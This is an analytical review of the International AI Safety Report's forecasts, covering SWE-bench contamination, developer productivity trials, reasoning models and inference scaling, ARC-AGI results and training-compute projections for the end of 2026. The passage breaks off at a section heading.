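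SWE-bench Verified was one of four tests in the 2026 edition's main chart of scores. On 23 February 2026, twenty days after that edition came out, OpenAI published an audit declaring that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

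Faulty tests are likely to be more common among these 138 problems than in the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems on which models did badly. Even so, 59.4% of the 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that had not seen the original repairs would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, however good it was. A higher score could even be a bad sign, because the model may have passed a faulty test by remembering the repair.

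The two faults push the score in opposite directions, so subtracting a few points can't correct for them. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in which tests people use, but it was criticising a benchmark it had helped to create, and others came to agree. On 3 September Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". The fivefold or greater rise since early 2024 surely reflects real progress, since contamination alone would not explain so many new repairs, but the benchmark can no longer show how large that progress is.

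### Programmers at work

A more direct way to measure usefulness is to give people AI and see whether they get more done. Software is the best-studied case, and the results conflict. Bengio and colleagues report studies in which developers with AI assistants completed certain tasks 20 to 30% faster on average. Two of the three references for this claim have the asterisk that marks company work. The January 2025 edition gave a wider range, 8% to 56%, for GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant.

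The most substantial evidence in favour comes from workplace experiments at several large companies, in which developers with a code completion tool completed 26% more tasks. If they worked the same hours, that means about 21% less time per task. Less experienced developers gained more. However, a count of finished tasks does not measure their value or how much repair they needed later.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

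This design is stronger than most because the condition was chosen at random for each task, so the same people worked under both. The developers also misjudged their own speed, which casts doubt on the many surveys that ask programmers whether AI helps them. But the trial had only 16 participants, and they had unusually little to gain from AI. Bengio and colleagues suggest that such developers may write a change faster than they can explain it to an AI. The trial provides little evidence about new employees in unfamiliar codebases. The 2026 edition uses it to show that the evidence is inconclusive, which seems right.

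METR ran a second trial with newer tools and a larger group, and published the results in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range of 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less, and that range also included no effect. METR did not trust these estimates because many developers held back tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the true saving may be larger. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that it needed a new study design to measure by how much. The 19% slowdown is best read as a finding about early 2025.

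Completing tasks faster does not necessarily lead to a matching increase in useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Mert Demirer and Leon Musolff were also two of the economists behind the figure of 26%.

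A simple calculation suggests how this could happen. Suppose AI makes people 2.8 times as fast at writing code (an increase of 180%) but doesn't speed up the rest of the work, which is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. Releases would then rise by 30% if writing code had taken up a little over a third of the total effort. This is only a rough illustration, because 180% is the top of the range and the extra activity may include a lot of poor code. The missing downloads are harder to explain, and they may mean that much of the extra software is of little use to anyone.

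The judgement that existing tests "do not reliably reflect" performance in real settings has held up. Within eight months, the organisation that had screened the best-known coding benchmark gave up on it, and Epoch AI, which supplied the chart, called it flawed. The gap between coding activity and releases shows a similar problem outside the laboratory. But this doesn't mean AI is useless at work. METR's estimates moved in AI's favour, and a reader who ignored rising scores because of the evaluation gap would have been badly surprised by 2026.

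### Will adoption catch up?

Even when AI can do a job well, organisations may take a long time to adopt it. Bengio and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether this delay will shrink quickly or persist as a long-term constraint.

People who expect the gap to shrink can point to programming, where AI assistants spread widely within one to four years of their release. They expect other sectors to follow once companies see concrete productivity gains and worry about competitors getting ahead. The public has also adopted AI quickly. By the time of the 2026 edition, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and AI had spread faster than the personal computer did.

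Those who expect a long delay argue that organisations and regulators need years to adapt, whatever the technology can do. Their best example is medicine, where AI that matches doctors' diagnoses in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Small and medium-sized companies, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, computing infrastructure and money to adopt AI. Experts also forecast that self-driving vehicles will still be in limited use in 2030, citing regulation, public resistance and infrastructure.

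How fast AI spreads depends on what holds organisations back. If they mostly doubt that AI is worth the trouble, visible success should remove that doubt, and a few profitable examples could change a whole industry. If the obstacles are approval, liability and retraining, success elsewhere won't speed up adoption much. Programming fits the first explanation well, because a company can try an assistant in an afternoon, test the code and throw it away, which a hospital can't do with a diagnosis. So fast adoption among programmers is weak evidence about medicine, and slow adoption in medicine is weak evidence about office work in general.

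The two sides also measure different things. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts among the 700 million. It is much rarer for a company to reorganise a department around AI, and Bengio and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which only 5% of task-specific generative AI systems, and 40% of general-purpose language models, successfully reached production. Both sides could be right if use keeps spreading rapidly while its economic effects arrive slowly.

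Software gives some support to the slower view, because adoption went furthest there and releases still rose far less than activity. But the dispute is unresolved. The report gives no date by which the delay should have ended and does not indicate which view is more likely. According to the report, government rules that assume rapid deployment may come too early, while rules that assume slow adoption may be too weak if deployment suddenly speeds up.

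## Reasoning models and compute spent at the time of use

Many of the highest scores in the previous section come from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When the interim report came out in May 2024, no company sold such a model. OpenAI released o1-preview that September, and about a year later Bengio and colleagues described reasoning models in their Transformer article as "background infrastructure" that millions of people used every day. In the October 2025 update, Bengio explains that "reasoning" refers to the longer, step-by-step responses that anyone can observe, and that researchers and philosophers still debate whether the models reason in a deeper sense.

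### How a reasoning model works

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and does a limited amount of computing for each one. It can therefore do very little work on a hard question if it has to answer immediately. Writing out intermediate results first, in a chain of thought, lets it do more computing and use those results when it produces later tokens.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" before checking the clues, then invents a justification for each line. A reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares each with the clues, and chooses the coffee bean.

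People could already get some of this benefit by telling an ordinary model to think step by step. In 2024, developers began training models to do it well, mostly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer.

OpenAI did not publish the details of its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each one a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right attempt scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the text of the right attempts more likely and that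 of the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to grade the individual steps. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems of suitable difficulty.

DeepSeek applied this to a base model without first showing it any worked solutions. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so answers are easy to check.

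A developer can also run the model several times on the same question and choose among the answers. The simplest way to choose is a majority vote, which raised DeepSeek's 71.0% to 86.7%. Voting helps if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. For example, if there is only one possible wrong answer and each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of five independent attempts is right about 68% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy to about 32% if each attempt has only a 40% chance.

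Choosing an answer is much easier when a program can check each one. One success is then enough, and the chance of at least one in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of solving the problem in 20 attempts. This is a large part of why mathematics and programming have gained so much from extra compute.

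All of this makes each question more expensive. If a direct answer takes 300 tokens and a chain of thought adds another 15,000, the question costs roughly 50 times as much, and ten attempts make it about 500 times as much. The January 2025 edition notes that users of OpenAI's o1-mini could not access its chains of thought, so they got fewer visible words per dollar than the price suggested.

The same edition cites two studies of how performance grows with compute at the time of use. Both found a roughly logarithmic relationship, meaning that each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of performance. Going from 500 units of compute to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from one to two, but takes 500 times as much additional compute.

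### The s1 experiment

The 2026 edition's chart of inference-time scaling comes from Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), who wanted the simplest method that would work. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions chosen from about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They used one of Google's Gemini models to write a chain of thought for each question. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

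They then controlled how long the model thought. To shorten its thinking, they inserted the marker that ends the chain of thought, which forced it to answer. To lengthen it, they replaced that marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model produced it. The model then continued, and sometimes corrected a mistake.

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | GPQA Diamond (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|
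| Before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1, stopping when it chose to | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| s1, made to continue | 56.7% | 59.6% |

The extra thinking time in the last row gained the model two AIME problems and six science questions, much less than the fine-tuning did. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that the gains levelled off after about six forced continuations, when the model was likely to repeat itself. Bengio and colleagues say that more compute led to "substantially better results", which is true of the whole curve, but the lower part of the curve shows a model that the researchers had cut off before it finished. The experiment gives good evidence that a reasoning model needs enough time to think, but weaker evidence that a developer can keep improving accuracy by giving it more.

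### Before and after o1

The interim report of May 2024 already covered most of these ideas. It noted that many post-training methods improved a model's score on a given benchmark as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and in some cases more than 20 times. These methods included structuring a model's reasoning and picking the best of several answers. But the report treated them as one of several ways to improve algorithms, and it explained progress mainly by bigger training runs and more data.

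The judgement about the value of these methods proved correct. If anything, the comparison made them look too much like a way to get the same results with less training. Nobody in 2024 knew how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, or whether any amount would have been enough.

The January 2025 report discussed o1 prominently. Bengio wrote that it scored 83% on the qualifying exam for the Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o, and ranked at the 89th percentile of human competitors on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. He attributed much of the improvement to training the model on chains of thought it had generated itself, so that it could learn which ones led to success. The chapter described inference scaling as "potentially more effective" than the older approach and as another way to make progress if the returns from larger training runs diminished.

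Later events bore out that judgment. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, a very large model that had improved about as much as expected for its size. According to Bengio and colleagues, its successor, GPT-5, probably used less training compute and did better on a range of tests.

### The o3 announcement

On 20 December 2024, 15 days after the writing cut-off for the January edition, OpenAI announced test results for its next reasoning model, o3. On FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, o3 scored 25.2%, while no earlier model had exceeded 2%. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 71.7%, compared with 48.9% for o1.

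The most surprising result came from ARC-AGI, a puzzle test that the AI researcher François Chollet created in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people can do this without special knowledge, but GPT-4o scored only 5%. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (Chollet, 2024) reported o3's results at two levels of compute on 100 puzzles that Chollet had kept off the internet.

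| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens for all 100 puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 33 million | 75.7% | About $20 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | Not published |

In both settings, o3 used about 55,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra compute in the high setting went to more attempts, not longer ones. The high setting used 172 times the compute, about 7.4 doublings, and scored 11.8 percentage points higher. That is 1.6 points per doubling, which fits the logarithmic pattern reasonably well, though two results are too few to establish a curve.

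Multiplying $20 by 172 gives roughly $3,400 per puzzle for the high setting, whereas Chollet estimated that a person would solve one for about $5. The $3,400 figure was probably too low. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, later raised its estimate to as much as $30,000, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* (2025). At that price, the low setting would have cost about $170 per puzzle.

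There are other reasons to be careful with these scores. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, which the rules allow but which makes comparison with other models harder. It had also paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, though it said it had not trained on them. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was different from the one tested in December, and it was cheaper and weaker. The ARC Prize Foundation measured it at 41% and 53% on the same kind of ARC-AGI puzzle, depending on the setting, and Epoch AI got about 10% on FrontierMath.

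SWE-bench Verified scores show a similar discrepancy. The October 2025 update gave a figure of just over 60%, about ten points below what OpenAI had claimed for o3 in December 2024. The update's figure came from Epoch AI, which probably used different scaffolding and less compute than OpenAI.

Bengio responded to the announcement in the Chair's note at the front of the January edition. He wrote that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought the ARC-AGI result out of reach. His two main inferences were that the pace of progress might stay high or even accelerate, and that giving models more compute per problem might overcome earlier limitations. He added that extra compute generally makes models more expensive to use. The note gave no figures for o3, although Chollet had published the cost of the low setting.

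Bengio said there was no public information about o3's abilities in real use, particularly on open-ended tasks, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. This caution was justified, given how the released model compared with the announced one.

Bengio was right on both points. Gains continued at a high pace through 2025, and every leading developer adopted inference scaling. The note is probably the best forecasting in the January edition, although he wrote it in a few weeks and had to work from a company's announcement.

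### DeepSeek-R1 and falling costs

The note also cites R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that researchers were bringing down the cost of inference scaling. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about the same as o1. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output for o1, 27 times the $2.19 that DeepSeek charged for R1. Part of this gap may have been OpenAI's profit margin, but DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone with enough chips could run it.

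Costs kept falling. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 98% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles at $0.52 per puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The score is much higher than that of o3's low setting, and the cost per puzzle is between 40 and 330 times lower, depending on which estimate for o3 is right. Developers had more than a year to train on similar puzzles, so the comparison overstates how much cheaper reasoning in general has become, but Bengio's judgement about costs has still proved correct.

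Developers can make reasoning cheaper through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student learns to imitate the teacher's chains of thought instead of discovering them by trial and error. s1, for example, was trained this way with Gemini as the teacher. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation can't advance the frontier by itself, because someone has to build the teacher, but it can spread advanced abilities quickly, even from models whose weights are secret.

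The report's main example is partly wrong. The report says that DeepSeek used R1's outputs to fine-tune smaller student models, "including DeepSeek-V3", for about $10,000, and that V3's pre-training costs were not reported. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, before R1, and built R1 by further training V3's base model. Both have 671 billion parameters (weights), so V3 isn't smaller than R1.

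The statement does have a basis in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes using an early model from the R1 series to generate some of the examples for V3's fine-tuning. The report is also the source of the $10,000, which covers all of V3's post-training and is based on 5,000 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It puts pre-training at about 2.7 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million, but leaves out the cost of earlier experiments and of buying the chips.

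The models actually distilled from R1 were six smaller ones, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba and Meta. They support the 2026 edition's general point better than V3 does. A 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 72.6%, with far less compute.

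The mistake matters because a policymaker could conclude that $10,000 pays for a leading model, when it covers only the last stage of development for a company that has already spent millions on the earlier stages. A student model also needs a capable base model to start from, and cheap distillation is possible for everyone else because a few companies give theirs away.

### The October update and the Olympiad

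By October 2025, reasoning was the main subject of the capability section. Bengio wrote that reinforcement learning and extra compute at the time of use had "primarily driven" the year's advances, whereas larger models had driven earlier advances. A few pages later, he more cautiously attributed recent improvements to these methods "in significant part". Pre-training continued, and the four largest training runs to date all produced models published in 2025.

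The best evidence in the update came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language within the competition's time limits. About one in nine human contestants won gold that year.

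The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. They were also the kind that suits reasoning models best, with a definite answer or proof and a great deal of earlier competition material to learn from. The 2026 edition mentions that the systems were specialised for mathematics, that the tests were structured, and that reasoning models can still produce irrelevant or repetitive chains of thought. The mathematics AI produced during 2026 shows that the gold medals were not a fluke of the competition format.

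The 2026 edition repeats the October judgement in a milder form. It says that capability improvements "increasingly" come from post-training and from compute at the time of use, while larger training runs still help. The evidence supports this for the period the edition covers. It is harder to tell whether this also holds for models released since, because companies rarely publish how they divide their compute between these stages.

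Post-training has also become expensive. The enhancement methods covered in the January 2025 edition mostly used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, but DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3's final training run. In July 2025 xAI said that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. Developers at the frontier who want the best results now have to pay for growing amounts of pre-training, post-training and compute at the time of use.

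### Beyond mathematics and code

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about whether the gains from reasoning will extend beyond mathematics and programming. They write that most of the evidence comes from those two fields and that researchers need to test the models on areas such as legal and scientific reasoning.

The case for doubt is that a program can check a proof or code but not a legal strategy, a novel or a scientific hypothesis. If developers train a model on its own unchecked outputs in such areas, errors can build up from one generation to the next, a problem known as model collapse. One possible solution is to train a separate model to judge the outputs, which could work wherever judging an answer is easier than producing it. The 2026 edition calls this approach "largely theoretical".

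Some researchers also doubt that the models reason in a general way, even where answers can be checked. The October update describes *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), in which reasoning models failed on all problems above a certain complexity, although they had enough compute to continue. On one of its puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed as the stack of discs grew. Moving a stack of *n* discs from one peg to another takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.

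Critics replied that a model writing out thousands of moves runs into its output limit, and that some versions of another puzzle in the study had no solution. A model that can write code solves the Tower of Hanoi with a short program. The study shows that models lose track of long procedures when they have no tools, but it is weak evidence about whether they understand the rule.

The ARC-AGI series is a better test, because its puzzles don't involve mathematics or programming and each new version targets what current models do badly. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids with more complicated rules. The average person solved about 60% of its puzzles, while the public version of o3 solved less than 3%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%.

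This was a large gain in 11 months, though not necessarily in general reasoning. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in its *ARC Prize 2025 Results and Analysis* that an earlier version of Deep Think had used the test's colour codes in its chain of thought, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The model had evidently seen many ARC puzzles in training. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice on this type of puzzle, which developers can generate without limit.

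The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 partly to get around this problem. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. Scoring squares the ratio of a person's action count to the player's, so an AI that needs ten times as many actions as a person to complete a level gets 1% for it. People can solve all of the games, but the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score at launch was about 0.5%.

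The foundation put Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The lower figure is the right one to compare with the other models' scores, because all the models were tested with the same standard software. The higher figure suggests that much of what Astra lacked was a way to keep track of what it had learned. The foundation did not claim that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

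These results are strong evidence against the view that reasoning models can only do mathematics and code. A model given no instructions has to guess the rules, test the guess and revise it, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by reasoning. However, ARC-AGI-3 can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning training and how much from better scaffolding or practice on similar games. Games also have a clear winning state, so the results extend the evidence to a new subject but not to a new kind of feedback, and the doubters think feedback is what matters.

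There is less evidence from work that a program can't mark. Patwardhan, Dias, Proehl and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built *GDPval*, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Experienced professionals compare the AI's document or spreadsheet with one made by a human expert, without knowing which is which. The researchers found that telling a model to reason for longer improved its results, so extra reasoning does seem to help with such work. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat the human expert in 83% of comparisons.

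OpenAI designed GDPval and published the scores for its own model. The test's tasks are also well specified and self-contained, unlike most of a lawyer's work. Even so, GDPval scores are closer than any ARC score to the evidence that Bengio and colleagues asked for.

The open question has two parts. The doubt that reasoning gains would extend beyond mathematics and programming is *overtaken*, at least for problems with a clear test of success. Whether the gains will be as large in fields where experts disagree about the right answer is *unresolved*. A model can score higher in those fields by writing more persuasively, and a human grader may not be able to tell that apart from better judgement.

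## The projection of training compute for the end of 2026

In May 2024, before reasoning models changed how developers spend computing power, most discussion of future progress was about larger training runs. The interim report published that month projected that, if recent trends continued, developers would by the end of 2026 train some models with 40 to 100 times the compute of the most compute-intensive models of 2023, using training methods 3 to 20 times more efficient. Because it gives numbers and a date, this forecast is easier to check than any other in the series, and the end of 2026 is less than three months away.

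### Scaling laws

The forecast covers the resources used to train models and does not predict what those models will be able to do. Developers pay for larger training runs because of scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to experimental results, that relate a model's performance to its size, training data and compute.

In the best-known scaling laws, performance means how well a model predicts the next token. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. Lower is better, since a model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of about 1.39, while one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of about 0.69.

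The first two reports reproduce a chart by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained hundreds of language models of different sizes in 2022 and fitted this formula:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, and developers get the most from extra compute by increasing *N* and *D* by about the same factor. With ten times the compute, developers can therefore train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text, which shrinks each of the last two terms by about 30%. With a hundred times the compute, both terms roughly halve.

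Scaling laws let a company train small, cheap models, fit a curve to their performance and estimate how good a very expensive model will be before paying for it. OpenAI and Google used them this way when they developed GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

Scaling laws are not guaranteed to hold beyond the range of the experiments. Researchers have proposed theories to explain them, but they remain observed patterns. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that scaling laws had held over million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute, though some rested on little data. He added that nobody had scientifically established a breakdown, despite news reports of one. The 2026 edition adds that the laws predict technical measurements, so a model's value to its users may not rise as smoothly as its loss falls.

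### Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers also cannot tell from a smooth fall in loss which skills a larger model will have. For example, language models could add large numbers accurately only above a certain size, and only when told to work step by step. Researchers call abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack "emergent".

Some researchers argue that the suddenness comes from how people measure the skill. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right jumps from 3% to 33% to 77%. Counting correct digits would show steady improvement.

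The argument is a good reason to doubt that abilities come from nowhere, but it is less reassuring for an official who needs to know when a model will be able to complete a whole task. By January 2025 researchers had made some progress in predicting emergent abilities. A year later Bengio and colleagues still could not say whether better methods would make the jumps predictable. On some tasks larger models do worse, and a few of these declines reverse at still larger sizes. So even if the compute projection proves exactly right, no one can work out from it what the models of late 2026 will be able to do.

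### Rebuilding the projection

The interim report estimated that training compute had grown about fourfold a year. Three years of growth at that rate, from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, would multiply compute by 64 (4 × 4 × 4), near the middle of the projected range of 40 to 100. The ends of that range correspond to growth of about 3.4-fold and 4.6-fold a year.

The report estimated that training methods improve by a factor of 1.5 to 3 each year, which gives a factor of 3.4 to 27 over three years. It put the three-year upper end at 20, perhaps because returns to this work might soon diminish.

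The yearly rates come from historical data. The average compute for a notable model had doubled about every six months since 2010. Hardware improved by about 1.3 times a year, which explains only a small part of this growth. Most of it came from companies buying more chips and using them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. Training data also grew, from about two billion tokens for the first Transformer in 2017 to over three trillion for the largest datasets in 2023.

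Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute developers needed in different years to reach the same level of performance. For one level of image recognition, the amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it has halved about every eight months since 2012, an improvement of 2.8 times a year.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
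| Training compute, growth per year | 4 times | 4 times | 5 times |
| Training data, growth per year | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | 1.5 to 3 times | 3 times | 2 to 6 times |
| Projected compute | 40 to 100 times the largest 2023 models by the end of 2026 | About 100 times by the end of 2026, 10,000 times by 2030 | About 3,000 times today's largest models by 2030 |
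| Projected efficiency gain by the end of 2026 | 3 to 20 times | About 27 times | – |

The January 2025 edition raised the compute projection to the top of the earlier range without changing the growth rate, probably because it used a different starting date. Compute that grows fourfold each year increases 100-fold in about three years and four months, so growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would reach 100-fold in mid-2026.

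The 2026 edition raised the estimated growth in training compute from 4 to 5 times a year, but this does not necessarily mean that growth had sped up. The older figure covers notable models of all kinds since 2010, while the newer one covers only the most compute-intensive models. Epoch AI estimates growth of about 5 times a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6, so the two figures are barely distinguishable. The wider range for efficiency mostly reflects uncertainty, since the main estimate was still 3 times a year but any value from 2 to 6 was consistent with the data.

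The 2026 chapter has two mistakes in its arithmetic. Its list of key points says compute will grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text says 3,000-fold. At 5 times a year, 125-fold is three years of growth and 3,000-fold is about five, and only five years fits a projection from 2025 to 2030. The chapter also says that if efficiency grows at the upper bound of the estimates, 10 to 100 times less compute will be needed by 2030. But the upper bound is 6 times a year, which would give about 1,300 times in four years. A reduction of 10 to 100 times is closer to the result of growth at 2 or 3 times a year.

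### Which model to count from

Checking the projection requires knowing how much compute was used to train the largest models of 2023, but most of the companies that trained them did not publish this. The largest publicly reported figure was 10^25 FLOP, for Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection AI. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

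GPT-4 is the better baseline, because the projection refers to the most compute-intensive models, whether or not their compute figures are published. A comparison in the interim report also suggests this baseline. The report gives 3 × 10^16 FLOP for Google's 2013 Word2vec model and calls that "around a billion-fold smaller than current frontier models", which puts the frontier at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The January 2025 edition names GPT-4 as the starting point.

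With GPT-4 as the baseline, a model would need between 8 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP to match the projection. With Inflection-2 as the baseline, it would need half as much, between 4 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with Inflection-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 10^25 | 0.5 times | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | – | 2 times |
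| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Above 10^26 | Over 5 times | Over 10 times |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 2 × 10^26 | 10 times | 20 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | 25 times | 50 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Under 10 times | Under 20 times |

xAI's Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders make such estimates by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the training time. xAI trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 chips that can each do about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieved 40% of that speed for three months, the total was about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. An estimate like this can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the interim report allows for a factor of five for models whose training compute is undisclosed, such as GPT-4.

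The figure for GPT-4.5 is based on *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, which estimates that the model's pre-training used 10 times as much compute as GPT-4's. This is consistent with Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, which quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company was aiming for "another 10x jump". OpenAI had to spread the training over several clusters of chips because no single cluster was large enough.

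### Has anyone reached the target?

As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, which used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4's and 50 times as much as Inflection-2's. The projection therefore came true a year and a half early if the baseline is Inflection-2, but had not yet come true if the baseline is GPT-4.

Grok 4 was exactly on the projected path when it came out, 28 months after GPT-4. Growth of 4 times a year gives a factor of 25 over that time. If the trend had continued, the largest run would have passed 40 times GPT-4's training compute around November 2025 and 100 times in July 2026. Either growth in the largest runs paused after Grok 4, or some company did a larger run and outsiders could not tell.

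Companies had enough chips to go further. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. A run using the projected 40 to 100 times GPT-4's training compute would have taken it two to five months. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double the monthly number by the end of 2026, which would cut the time to between one and two and a half months. But one large run is harder to organise than many separate ones, and companies also need their chips for experiments and serving customers.

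Public information doesn't settle whether any company has trained a model that meets the projection. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question about whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. According to its background text, developers often keep their figures proprietary. Epoch AI's counts cover only announced models whose compute it can estimate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is too recent for the July figures. The projection refers to models that developers "will" have trained by the end of the year, so a model that a company has trained but not released would also satisfy it.

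The compute half of the projection is unresolved. On public evidence, the largest known training run, Grok 4's, used an estimated 25 times as much compute as GPT-4's, short of the projection's lower bound of 40 times. However, the estimate for GPT-4 could be off by more than that gap. Passing the lower bound would take a run only about 1.6 times the size of Grok 4's, and at least one company will probably have done that by the end of December 2026, 17 months after Grok 4. Reaching the upper end of the range looks much less certain.

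The growth rate behind the projection held up well until mid-2025, but the compute was used differently. The January 2025 edition defines its figure of 4 times a year as growth in pre-training compute, while the estimate for Grok 4 includes a large amount of reinforcement learning. If xAI divided its compute equally between the two stages, Grok 4's pre-training used only about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4's, well below what the projected growth rate implies.

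### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

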